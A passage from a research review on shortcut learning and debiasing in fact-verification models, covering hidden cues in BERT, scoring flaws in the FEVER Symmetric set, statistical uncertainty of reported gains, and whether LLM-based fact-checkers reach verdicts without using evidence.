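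The debiasing methods were reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation. All three used probabilities from a bias model that relied on the known cue, and these probabilities were set to 0.5 for examples without the cue. To measure reliance, the researchers checked how often BERT's prediction matched the label that a cue pointed to, using data in which the cues were independent of the correct answer. The predictions of a model that does not use a cue should match that cue's label about half the time.

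After ordinary training, BERT's predictions matched the known cue in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the task. Reweighting and product of experts cut this to between 47% and 50%, which looks like complete success. Confidence regularisation was less reliable, with results from 42% to 68%. The next table shows how often the predictions matched the hidden cue. Its last column gives the ordinary model's accuracy on examples with neither cue, which indicates how well BERT had learned each task.

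| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First numbers | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% | 94.5% |
| Sums | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% | 83.0% |
| Divisibility | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% | 49.9% |
| Synonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 67.6% |
| Logic | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% | 100.0% |
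| Pronouns | 72.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 50.2% |

Reliance on the hidden cue rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involve confidence regularisation. Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing consistently increases reliance on the hidden cue, which is true of the other two methods. These results are much stronger evidence of shift than a disappointing test score, because the researchers knew what the hidden cue was and measured its influence directly.

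The shift is mostly larger on harder tasks. On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, which BERT never learned, reweighting and product of experts made it follow the hidden cue almost every time. On the comparison of first numbers, which it learned well, reliance on that cue rose by only six or seven points. The logic task is a worrying exception, because BERT could do it perfectly, yet after reweighting its predictions matched the hidden cue 90.4% of the time when that cue was present. A test set without either cue would not have revealed this, since BERT still scored 99.7% on such examples.

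Wrong labels in the training data make the shift worse. When the researchers mislabelled a growing share of the synonym examples, reweighted and product-of-experts models relied more on the hidden cue. Models relied on the hidden cue most when the researchers deleted every example that contained the known cue. A larger model, DeBERTa, behaved much like BERT on the three sentence tasks.

Suppressing one cue, such as a background or watermark, also makes image classifiers rely more on others. Li and others (2023) documented this effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls it puzzling and notes that the field lacks a theory of when it occurs.

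It is unclear how far these results carry over to FEVER, because the planted cues were independent of each other, whereas FEVER's phrases overlap and a claim-only bias model can discount many of them at once. The experiments do show that a method can remove nearly all reliance on the cue it targets and still leave the model as dependent on an artefact as before.

### When there is no second cue

Ravichander and colleagues also repeated the experiment without the hidden cue, so the debiasing covered every shallow feature they had planted in the data. Reweighting and product of experts again reduced reliance on the known cue to about the level of chance.

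Only the comparison of first numbers clearly benefited, with accuracy on examples without the cue rising from 86.7% to 95.5% with reweighting and 95.2% with product of experts. On the sums, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 83.2% and 69.8%, respectively, and on the logic task it fell from 99.9% to 90.0% and 97.6%. The divisibility and pronoun models were still close to guessing, and the best score on pronouns was 52.8%.

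Removing an artefact can therefore leave a model with nothing useful to replace it. But the pronoun task had only 2,080 training examples, and FEVER's training set is dozens of times larger. Models trained on VitaminC also changed their answers when the evidence changed, which suggests that models of this kind can learn to verify claims. The failure on pronouns doesn't show that debiasing fact-verification models is hopeless, but it is a reason to check what a debiased model has learned.

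### Damage to useful features

Suppressing a cue can also weaken features that the model needs. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied this in linear models using regularisation, which penalises the size of the model's weights. They assume that experts have identified some of the features that determine the output. The remaining inputs mix shortcuts with useful features that nobody has identified. The experimenter can't tell these apart, so the simplest penalties apply to both.

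If the shortcut correlates only with features that the experts have identified, the penalty works well, because the model drops the shortcut and gets the same information from those unpenalised features. If the shortcut correlates with a useful feature that the experts have missed, the penalty may suppress that feature instead of the shortcut. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, favours models with few features. In one synthetic experiment, a single shortcut carried much the same information as two useful features, and the L1 penalty moved all their weight to the shortcut.

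Hong and colleagues state that an L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, never increases the weight on a shortcut. A small example contradicts this. Suppose that the output equals a useful feature, and that a shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with that feature, with all variables scaled to unit variance. An unpenalised model gives the useful feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. If the loss is the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, the weight on the shortcut becomes

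$$\hat\beta_s=\frac{0.9\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-0.81}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, this is 0.225, and the weight on the useful feature falls to 0.725. The model now relies on a shortcut that it previously ignored, because the penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one. The paper's experiments support this calculation rather than the general statement. When the shortcut correlated with unidentified features, both the L1 and L2 penalties made the model depend on it more.

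A penalty that varied with each feature's estimated effect on the output avoided the problem in the synthetic tests. However, the researchers had set the effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, so they had already specified which feature to suppress.

They also tested the penalties on MultiNLI, using training data in which contradictions contained negation words and test data in which entailments did. Penalties strong enough to reduce the weight on negation also damaged the predictions. On images of handwritten digits whose colour revealed the label, a suitable penalty reduced reliance on colour and improved the predictions. These results fit the distinction between an irrelevant cue, such as colour, and a necessary one, such as negation. They bear only indirectly on product of experts, which discounts examples rather than penalising weights.

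### Cues spread over the evidence

In fact verification, a claim-only bias model cannot discount cues in the evidence, so a model debiased with one may come to rely on those cues instead. In *Causal Walk*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (2024) found such a cue in PolitiHop, a dataset that pairs each political claim with about four relevant sentences and 24 irrelevant ones on average. A sentence beginning "The post was flagged as part" appears 85 times in the training set and correlates strongly with REFUTES, so a model could use it to label those examples without reading the claim.

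Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier methods deal with shallow patterns, such as negation words in claims, and miss patterns that extend over several pieces of evidence. Their own model treats the claim and each sentence as points in a graph, $G$. It starts at the claim, moves from sentence to sentence with probabilities that it learns in training, and predicts the label $L$ from the resulting path $r$:

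$$P(L\mid do(G))=\sum_r P(r\mid G)\sum_g P(g)\,P(L\mid r,g)$$

The notation $do(G)$ means setting the input to $G$ rather than just observing it. The outer sum covers the possible paths, of which the model keeps the three most likely. The inner sum evaluates each path against a range of typical graphs $g$, not just the one it came from, which should reduce the influence of that graph's artefacts. Statisticians call this front-door adjustment.

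A path-based debiasing method works only if the path carries the graph's whole effect on the label and the artefacts affect the choice of path only through the graph. This is hard to guarantee because the model learns its paths from labels that include the artefacts, so it can learn a path that leads straight to the flagged sentence.

The next table compares it with BERT and with CLEVER, which subtracts a claim-only model's output. For Hard PolitiHop, GPT-4 wrote misleading sentences to replace the irrelevant ones. Symmetric PolitiHop combines original claims with similar ones from GPT-4 that have the opposite label. The FEVER tests leave out the NOT ENOUGH INFO class.

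| Model | PolitiHop | Hard PolitiHop | FEVER | Adversarial FEVER | Symmetric PolitiHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.00% | 71.50% | 82.14% | 59.08% | – |
| CLEVER | 76.00% | 73.00% | 78.68% | 59.85% | – |
| CLEVER with a graph | 78.00% | 75.50% | 86.24% | 59.47% | 52.05% |
| Causal Walk, no adjustment | 77.00% | 77.00% | 87.86% | 60.86% | – |
| Causal Walk | 80.00% | 79.00% | 90.19% | 62.13% | 57.02% |

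Causal Walk has the highest score in every column, but most of its eight-point gain over BERT on FEVER comes from the graph and the paths, and the adjustment adds only 2.3 points. The PolitiHop differences are also less reliable because the test set appears to be small. Scores there differ in steps of half a point, which implies about 200 examples, so the adjustment's three-point gain amounts to about six examples.

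The Symmetric column is the most informative. With only two labels, SUPPORTS and REFUTES, guessing would score 50%. The four models tested scored between 51% and 57%, although they reached 87% to 89% on PolitiHop's adversarial claims with the same two labels. CLEVER's subtraction wasn't enough to make a model weigh the evidence properly.

These results are consistent with a shift in reliance from claim cues to evidence cues, but they don't demonstrate one, because Zhang and colleagues measured only accuracy. CLEVER may rely on evidence cues no more than BERT does. A direct test would delete the flagged sentence from examples where the remaining evidence is enough to determine the label, then check whether debiased models change their predictions more than ordinary models do.

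### A search for many shortcuts

Ordinary classifiers rely on several cues at once, so one that has been debiased against a single cue can still use the others. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for such cues in MultiNLI. They asked GPT-4o to propose surface patterns from unlabelled examples, written as short programs, such as one that checks whether the second sentence contains a negation word. They cut the 625 proposals to 172 by removing duplicates and faulty programs, then used statistical tests to select ten.

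The researchers tested which patterns a model used by having GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove each pattern while preserving the correct label, then measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 accepted rewrites had kept their label.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. When the two sentences shared more than two words, removing the overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 15 percentage points. Removing negation words lowered the probability of contradiction by about eight points. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It had no detectable effect on either model, although the test used only 27 examples.

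Ravuru and Srivastava then debiased BERT against all nine patterns and repeated the measurement. Retraining on balanced groups of examples reduced the average effect of removing a pattern by 60% to 62%, depending on the variant. Product of experts reduced it by 52%, but its results varied widely between runs. About two-fifths to a half of the measured reliance therefore remained, even though every target had been identified in advance.

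The reduction is also hard to interpret. An average can hide an increase for one of the nine patterns. A model that becomes less confident overall will also show smaller changes in probability without relying less on shortcuts when it chooses an answer. Retraining only BERT's final layer cut the measured reliance by 62%, but accuracy on neutral pairs with negation words, where the negation cue is misleading, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. In one run with an L1 penalty, the weights on four of the patterns changed sign.

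Nobody searched the debiased models for new shortcuts. The researchers already had programs for more than 160 other patterns, though many were presumably too weak or too rare to matter. Testing BERT's reliance on these patterns before and after debiasing would show whether it had shifted to any of them. The existing results show that debiasing partly removed BERT's reliance on nine cues, but not whether that reliance shifted to others.

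### Would naming more cues prevent it?

Defenders of discounting can reply that incomplete bias models cause the shift, not the method itself. Ravichander and colleagues hid the second cue on purpose, and a bias model that captured both cues could have discounted both. Weak learners seem to offer a way to capture cues without listing them first, since the one Sanh and colleagues trained picked up negation and word overlap by itself.

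Ravichander and colleagues anticipate this reply. They suggest that their known cue can represent everything a weak learner detects, and the hidden cue whatever the weak learner misses but the main model can still learn. The flagged sentence in PolitiHop would be a hidden cue in this sense if the bias model saw only claims. The extension is reasonable, but they did not test it with a real weak learner.

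The evidence on methods that need no list of named patterns is mixed. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples that an ordinary model gets wrong. In the comparison by Ravuru and Srivastava, it raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 58.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 72.5%. Product of experts, which used the named patterns, did better on both models, at 63.8% and 78.0%. RoBERTa's errors may have been a poor guide to its shortcuts, because a model also gets some examples wrong just because they are hard.

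A better list of cues does not reliably help either. With product of experts on BERT, the patterns from UNMASK gave a higher HANS score (63.8%) than a list of single words (60.5%), although the score for the word list comes from one run. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not, the word list did better on the worst-performing group of comments (69.3%) than the UNMASK patterns (66.0%).

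Studies of several cues at once are a further reason for caution. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) concludes that methods that require explicit knowledge of the biases cannot handle multiple sources of bias. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for multiple shortcuts, but its stated aim is only to reduce their influence. When the data contained both a strong and a weak shortcut, performance was between the results for each one alone, and the researchers could only guess why.

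*Peel, Don't Whack* explains that two causal processes can produce identical training data but differ in which feature remains reliable elsewhere. Searching that data therefore cannot prove that a list of artefacts is complete, so the experimenter has to add some knowledge about the task.

Some of this knowledge is available in fact verification, because neither the claim nor the evidence should reveal the label by itself. An experimenter could therefore combine a bias model for the claim and another for the evidence in a product of experts, which would account for both "did not" and the flagged sentence in PolitiHop. But the number of words the claim and evidence share depends on both texts, as proper verification does, so neither bias model would detect it.

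## Whether a higher score on the Symmetric set shows that a model uses the evidence

Most of the evidence that debiasing works on FEVER comes from one test, the Symmetric set. Each of its claims occurs with both labels, so a model that ignores the evidence should do no better than chance, and a higher score suggests that a model has started using the evidence. This reasoning holds only if the score covers all four claim-evidence pairs in each group, and several published scores appear to leave one out. The set also lacks one of FEVER's three labels and is small enough for random variation to affect scores.

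### Which pairs the scores cover

The set's 956 pairs come from 239 original FEVER pairs, 99 labelled SUPPORTS and 140 labelled REFUTES. Schuster and colleagues drew these at random from pairs that NSMN had classified correctly, to measure how far its accuracy dropped on the new pairs. The originals are therefore probably easier than a random sample of FEVER. Since NSMN gets all 239 originals right by selection, its 58.7% on the generated pairs corresponds to about 69% on the whole set.

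The accuracies in the paper's results table cover only the generated pairs, and the first public release seems to contain only those pairs. The download page, *Symmetric evaluation set based on the FEVER (fact verification) dataset* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019), lists the scores under the heading "Symmetric (generated)", and the data file also has "generated" in its name. Removing the 239 original pairs from the total of 956 leaves 717, the same number of pairs on which Xu and colleagues tested CLEVER.

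Utama et al. and Lyu et al. link to the same page, so their version 1 scores very likely cover 717 pairs too. Karimi Mahabadi et al. and Sanh et al. do not say which pairs they used, but their ordinary BERT models scored 56.49% and 55.13%, close to the 57.46% on the download page.

### How to score 66.7% without the evidence

None of these papers calculates what a claim-only model can score when the original pairs are missing. The calculation below is therefore unpublished, but it follows from how the set is built.

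In one example, the evidence refutes the original claim, "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers". The generated claim is "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers", and the generated evidence says that he played only for the Giants. The table shows the other three claim-evidence pairs and the answers of two models that receive only the claim. One model links "did not" to REFUTES and its absence to SUPPORTS, and the other does the reverse.

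| Claim | Evidence | Correct label | Original cue | Reverse cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not play for the Lakers | Only the Giants | SUPPORTS | REFUTES (wrong) | SUPPORTS (right) |
| Played for the Lakers | Only the Giants | REFUTES | SUPPORTS (wrong) | REFUTES (right) |
| Played for the Lakers | 13 seasons with the Lakers | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS (right) | REFUTES (wrong) |
| **Score** | | | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

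The model with the reverse cue scores 66.7% without reading any evidence. On all four pairs, both models would score 50%, because the original cue predicts the missing pair's label correctly and the reverse cue does not.

The same reasoning works for any cue in the claim. The generated claim occurs once with each label, so a claim-only model that chooses between SUPPORTS and REFUTES always gets exactly one of those two pairs right. The original claim occurs only once, with the opposite of its FEVER label. If the model gives a share $q$ of the original claims their FEVER label, its accuracy on the three pairs is

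$$\frac{1+(1-q)}{3}=\frac{2-q}{3}$$

The claim-only RoBERTa model that Thorne and Vlachos trained on these two labels classified 79.1% of claims correctly. With that value of $q$, the formula gives about 40%, so a model that relies on FEVER's cues should score well below 50%. TinyBERT, the weak learner used by Sanh and colleagues, scored 43.1%, although it could also have lost points by predicting NOT ENOUGH INFO.

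A score cannot rule this out, but that does not show that any published model did it. A model that had completely reversed FEVER's cues and ignored the evidence would do terribly on the development set, and no debiased model does. The formula also limits how much a partial reversal can explain, because a model that answers from the claim alone has to lose three points on the original pairs to gain one on the generated pairs. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, product of experts lost 4.8 points on the development set and gained 5.7 on version 1 of the Symmetric set. If it lost about as much on the original pairs as on the development set, changes in how it used the claim alone would account for roughly 1.6 points of the gain.

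A model that combines the evidence with a reversed cue could escape this limit. The evidence might be clear enough for it to classify ordinary FEVER pairs correctly, while the reversed cue decides its answer on generated pairs where it is less sure. To check whether debiased models still behave like the bias model, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared their losses with the bias model's on each example, and found a weaker correlation after debiasing. This is good evidence that the models had moved away from the original cue, but reversing the cue would also weaken the correlation.

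### What version 2 changed

Version 2 adds new cases and splits the set into 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing, so researchers can tune their methods without using the test pairs. Both numbers are divisible by four, but 712 is not divisible by three. This suggests that version 2 includes the original pairs, although this is not stated on the download page.

The published scores fit this guess well. Utama and colleagues report 57.9% for ordinary BERT on version 1 and 64.4% on version 2. If version 2 consists of equally hard generated pairs plus the originals, BERT would have scored about 84% on the originals, close to its 85.8% on the development set. The same calculation with the scores from Lyu and colleagues gives 86%, compared with 87.1% on the development set.

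If the guess is right, version 2 closes the loophole, since a claim-only model with two labels would score exactly 50%. Gains are smaller on version 2 in the comparison by Utama and colleagues, where product of experts gained 3.8 points on version 1 but only 1.1 on version 2, and reweighting gained 3.8 and 2.1. Some shrinkage is expected because a quarter of the pairs would be easy, leaving little room for improvement, but this explains only about one point of the 2.7-point drop in the gain from product of experts.

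### A missing label and a remaining cue

Schuster and colleagues left NOT ENOUGH INFO out of the Symmetric set because examples with that label are easy to generate. But most models in these comparisons can still predict it, so they can score higher simply by predicting it less often, as in Thorne and Vlachos's fine-tuning experiment. If a model predicted it for 10% of the pairs and debiasing made the model choose at random between SUPPORTS and REFUTES instead, its score would rise by about five points. The published tables report only overall accuracy, so readers cannot tell how often this happened.

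On the Symmetric set, a model can also use cues that depend on both texts, such as the number of words they share. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that in FEVER the overlap between claim and evidence is 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted ones and 54% for the rest. In one Symmetric group, the claims and evidence call Tim Roth either English or American. A program that answers SUPPORTS when the claim's nationality also appears in the evidence, and REFUTES otherwise, gets all four pairs right.

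On the Magic Johnson group, a similar rule that looks for "Lakers" in the evidence gets only two of the four right, because it ignores "did not". The Symmetric set therefore tests more than word matching, but nobody seems to have counted how many groups are like Tim Roth's. A model could improve on those groups just by matching words in the evidence, which is barely verification.

### How far the reported scores agree

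Five papers report what are, or appear to be, version 1 scores for product of experts on BERT. The figures after ± are standard deviations across training runs.

| Paper | Bias model | Ordinary BERT | Product of experts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Claim-only | 56.49% | 66.25% | 9.8 |
| Mendelson and Belinkov | Claim-only | 56.0% ± 2.0 | 61.9% ± 1.6 | 5.9 |
| Lyu and colleagues | TinyBERT | 56.53% ± 0.78 | 62.19% ± 1.65 | 5.7 |
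| Sanh and colleagues | TinyBERT | 55.13% ± 1.5 | 59.95% ± 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Utama and colleagues | Claim-only | 57.9% ± 1.1 | 61.7% ± 1.5 | 3.8 |

Every paper reports a gain, so product of experts almost certainly raises the score, but the size of the gain is much less certain. The highest result, 66.25%, has no reported standard deviation. Mendelson and Belinkov reimplemented the same approach, with a claim-only bias model trained together with the main model, and their average over five runs was more than four points lower.

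Variation of this size makes it hard to rank methods. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, debiased focal loss with a TinyBERT bias model had the highest average, 62.2%, but its standard deviation was 3.9 points. Its lead of 0.3 points over claim-only product of experts is too small to show that it is the better method.

Comparisons across papers have also introduced mistakes. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues credit the reweighting method of Schuster and colleagues with a gain of 5.1 points because they compared its published score with their own, lower baseline. The gain over its original baseline was 3.3 points. Sanh and colleagues list 57.46% as a product-of-experts result, although the download page lists it as the ordinary model's score.

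In the original paper, reweighting lowered BERT's accuracy on FEVER's development pairs by 1.6 points. The download page also reports a repeat of the experiment, in which Schuster and colleagues used newer software and averaged five runs. This time, reweighting left development accuracy almost unchanged, at 85.95% compared with 85.85% without it, and raised the Symmetric score from 57.46% to 61.62%.

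The Symmetric set is still a common benchmark. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys seven methods tested on it and compares them largely by the gains reported in the original papers. The survey also describes a Chinese counterpart written by GPT-4, on which a strong Chinese model's accuracy fell from 86.69% to 57.84%.

### How much could be chance

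If the 717 pairs were independent, a score of 60% would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{717}}\approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.6 points in each direction. This is not the same as the variation between training runs, which comes from retraining a model and testing it on the same pairs. Averaging over more runs reduces that variation, but it does nothing about the fact that the whole test comes from 239 originals.

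The pairs are not independent, because those in the same group share claims and evidence. If a model tends to get all the pairs in a group right or all of them wrong, the test behaves more like one with 239 items, and the standard error approaches 3.2 points. Grouping can also reduce the standard error. A claim-only model gives both pairs with the generated claim the same label, so it always gets exactly one of them right, and that part of its score is fixed. If it picks a label for each claim at random, its standard error is about 1.1 points.

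When two models take the same test, the uncertainty of the difference between them depends on how often one is right and the other wrong. Let $g$ be the share of pairs that only the debiased model gets right and $l$ the share that only the ordinary model gets right. Ignoring the groups, the standard error of the gain $g-l$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{g+l-(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs. Consider a rise from 56% to 60%. If $g$ is 7% and $l$ is 3%, the standard error is 1.2 points and the gain is convincing. If $g$ is 22% and $l$ is 18%, the standard error is 2.4 points and the same gain could easily be chance. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests would give 2.6 points in both cases. A proper comparison therefore needs each model's answer to every pair, which accuracy tables do not provide.

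### Tuning on the test

Version 1 has no development set, so researchers could tune a method for it only on the test pairs. There is little sign that they did. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues kept default settings and avoided out-of-domain data in these experiments. Utama and colleagues' method has no settings of its own to tune, and they left a competing method at its default because the challenge sets lacked development data. Mendelson and Belinkov either reused settings known to work from earlier papers, which could reflect someone else's tuning, or chose settings by accuracy on ordinary data.

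The case of Lyu and colleagues is less clear. They compared several confidence thresholds and numbers of positives per example, and the values they used, 0.6 and 150, gave the highest accuracy on HANS, the inference challenge set. The threshold of 0.6 gave 68.3%, while the others gave between 64.9% and 67.1%. They do not say whether they chose the values for this reason. Even if they did, the Symmetric set was not directly involved, because they used the same values on FEVER.

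Tuning on a test set can produce gains as large as some of those in dispute. To match the procedure of a competing paper that had used HANS to select its model, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried five values of the focusing parameter in debiased focal loss and kept the best. Accuracy on HANS rose from 69.3% to 72.0%. Even if the parameter has no effect, choosing the best of five single runs adds about 1.9 points on average when scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

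### Changing or removing the evidence

Researchers could make the test stricter, using the same data, by giving credit only when a model correctly labels both pairs that contain the generated claim. The evidence reverses the label between the two pairs, so a model that uses only the claim would score zero, whichever cue it had learned. Random guessing between the two labels would score 25%. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay used a similar measure for VitaminC when they checked how often a model's answer changed with the evidence.

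Atanasova and colleagues removed part of the evidence instead. If the removed part was necessary, a model that relies on the evidence should no longer reach a verdict. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC separately, and used only test examples that all three had classified correctly. A program then deleted either a whole sentence or an optional phrase, such as a date or an adverb, while keeping the text grammatical.

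The researchers selected 3,000 cases from the results. In a third of them, all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient, in another third, all three treated it as insufficient, and in the rest, the models disagreed. Annotators then judged, without outside knowledge, whether the remaining text was enough to settle the claim.

The annotators found the evidence insufficient in 430 of the 1,000 cases where all three models treated it as sufficient. They agreed with the models in 972 of the 1,000 cases where all three treated it as insufficient. The researchers fixed the size of each group in advance, so the 43% is not an overall error rate, but it shows that these models often keep their verdict after losing information they should need.

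The models did worse when the evidence was missing a whole sentence than when it was missing only a phrase. The annotators judged FEVER cases where all three models had accepted the shortened evidence. They found it insufficient in 119 of 200 cases with a missing sentence and 51 of 200 with a missing phrase. For VitaminC, they found it insufficient in 49 of 200 cases with a missing phrase, so training on contrasting evidence did not clearly help here, although the two datasets contain different claims.

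The type of phrase also mattered. The models detected a missing date in 63% of the cases where it was needed, but a missing adverb in only 21%. For example, one claim states that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence still shows that he revised the screenplay, but not how much.

Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models relied on patterns in the claims or on knowledge from pretraining. This is plausible when a whole sentence is missing, but in the Rutowski example, a model could use the evidence and still judge it sufficient because it treats "revised" as close enough to "heavily revised". A model could also pass the test by counting shared words, because deleting words that the claim and evidence share makes the pair look more like FEVER's NOT ENOUGH INFO examples.

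Training on shortened evidence raised BERT's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, from 59.5 to 67.2 on the FEVER part of the new test. BERT's score on the ordinary FEVER test also rose, from 87.2 to 87.9. But Atanasova and colleagues did not test product of experts, reweighting or confidence regularisation, so it is still unknown whether the methods that raise Symmetric scores also help a model detect missing evidence.

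## Whether fact-checkers built on large language models still take shortcuts

Most models that researchers have debiased on FEVER are versions of BERT trained on FEVER itself. Fact-checkers in 2025 and 2026 are more often large language models prompted with a claim and retrieved passages. Many have had no special training in fact verification, so they have had less opportunity to learn FEVER's cues. But they can still reach a verdict without using the evidence, by relying on facts learned in pretraining or on new cues that the prompt may contain, such as a label that rates each source's reliability.

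Large language models may now have the opposite problem with negation, which is that they overlook it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared models' answers to pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation such as "never" or "by no means". The answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. These were not fact-checking prompts, but a model that overlooks "never" will also misjudge claims that contain it.

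### Verdicts without evidence

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* measured the accuracy of five open models with the claim alone and then with the correct evidence added. The claims came from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER whose evidence includes tables, and Climate-FEVER, which covers the climate. All claims were either supported or refuted.

| Model | HoVer, claim only / with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only / with evidence | Climate-FEVER, claim only / with evidence |
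|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% / 61% | 62% / 76% | 72% / 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% / 65% | 64% / 82% | 82% / 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% / 63% | 62% / 82% | 83% / 84% |

The high scores on Climate-FEVER are less impressive than they look, because the results for each label imply that one label accounts for about 72% of the claims. A program that always chose that label would match Llama-3.1-8B. On FEVEROUS, which has equal numbers of both labels, all five models scored between 61% and 64% from the claim alone. RoBERTa reached 79% on FEVER after training on its claims. The datasets differ, but the gap suggests that much of earlier models' claim-only accuracy came from learning patterns specific to one dataset, which a model without that training cannot exploit as easily.

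Tests on real-world claims give similar results. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, asked five models to judge 61,514 claims that fact-checking organisations had already rated. The models made more errors on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions, so wording may influence their verdicts, although factual claims may also just be harder to judge from memory. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.7% and declined to classify 10% of the claims. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3%, but declined to classify 43%. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, likewise found that Llama 3.1 answered "Not Enough Evidence" to nearly half of the claims when given only the claim text.

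How much retrieved evidence helps depends on what the claim is about. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tested the small model Phi-4-mini on nine datasets, scoring out of 100 how well it separated true claims from false ones. Retrieved evidence raised the average score from 69.1 to 76.5. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, the score rose from 53 to 72, but on simple claims about cities it was 96 without evidence and 95 with it. A high score on the city claims therefore can't be used to judge whether the model reads its evidence.

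Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, used a harder test, replacing the evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims with passages written for other claims on related topics. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters still called 43 claims supported or refuted, and one with 27 billion did so for 21. The smaller model was correct on 27 of these claims and the larger on 17, so the models were not just guessing. For some claims the passages may have been relevant by chance, and for others the models may have memorised the answers.

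The researchers also tested a procedure in which some copies of the smaller model proposed quotations and another copy checked them. For the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", this procedure quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365 and returned "refuted". This error looks like an old shortcut, because the passage and the claim had only the number 365 in common.

### Memory or wording

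Memorised knowledge differs from a dataset artefact because it can be true and useful outside the dataset. Benchmark contamination is a related problem that occurs when a model's training data includes the test claims or published fact-checks of them. A high claim-only score could come from artefacts, memorised knowledge or contamination, and the score alone does not show which.

Testing a model on claims about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, helps to separate the effects of memory and contamination from those of cues in the wording. Accuracy that depends on memory or contamination should fall on these newer claims, while wording cues should still work if people write the claims in the same way as before.

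Accuracy often falls on claims that date from after a model's training cutoff. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o scored 70.1% on claims from before 2024 and 48.7% on claims from after its cutoff. *VeriTaS* (2026) tested models without web search on claims spread over time and found that every model's error rose after its own cutoff. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the mean squared error rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. The average across models rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8, not much better than always answering that there is not enough information. Because the models have different cutoffs, a general increase in claim difficulty is unlikely to explain the rise, and much of the earlier accuracy evidently came from memory.

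*Matter-of-Fact* (2025) is an exception. Its claims come from materials science papers, and models judged claims from before and after their training cutoffs almost equally well. The paper rules out contamination and suggests that the models reason about whether a claim is feasible. That may be right, but cues in the wording would also be present in claims from after the cutoff, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models reasoned or relied on an artefact.

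A new claim may also depend on old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) therefore measures contamination more directly, by asking a model to write a fact-check from memory and comparing its evidence with the evidence in the published fact-check. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model to explain its verdicts on false claims about events after its cutoff. Of the 240 false claims in the final set, the model reported no reliable basis for its verdict on 108 and general knowledge for 122, for example that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips. It attributed nine verdicts to a familiar conspiracy pattern and one to a specific remembered fact. Recognising a pattern is the closest of these to using a wording cue, but the model's explanations may not accurately describe how it reached its verdicts.

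AI wrote those false claims, so they are not in the training data, but they may contain new cues. Proebsting and Poliak trained a classifier on SNLI's human-written data, showing it only the second sentence of each pair. It scored 88% on sentences written by GPT-4 and 72% on human ones, so GPT-4 had reproduced some of the crowd workers' habits in a stronger form. Training a small claim-only classifier on older claims and testing it on newer ones would show how much of a large model's accuracy the wording could explain.

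### Taking the evidence away

Researchers have also tried deleting evidence from large language models' prompts, as Atanasova and colleagues did for smaller models. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They deleted those sentences and asked again. If $a_0$ is the accuracy before the deletion and $a_1$ the accuracy after it, the model's immediate sensitivity is

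$$\mathrm{IS}=1-\frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

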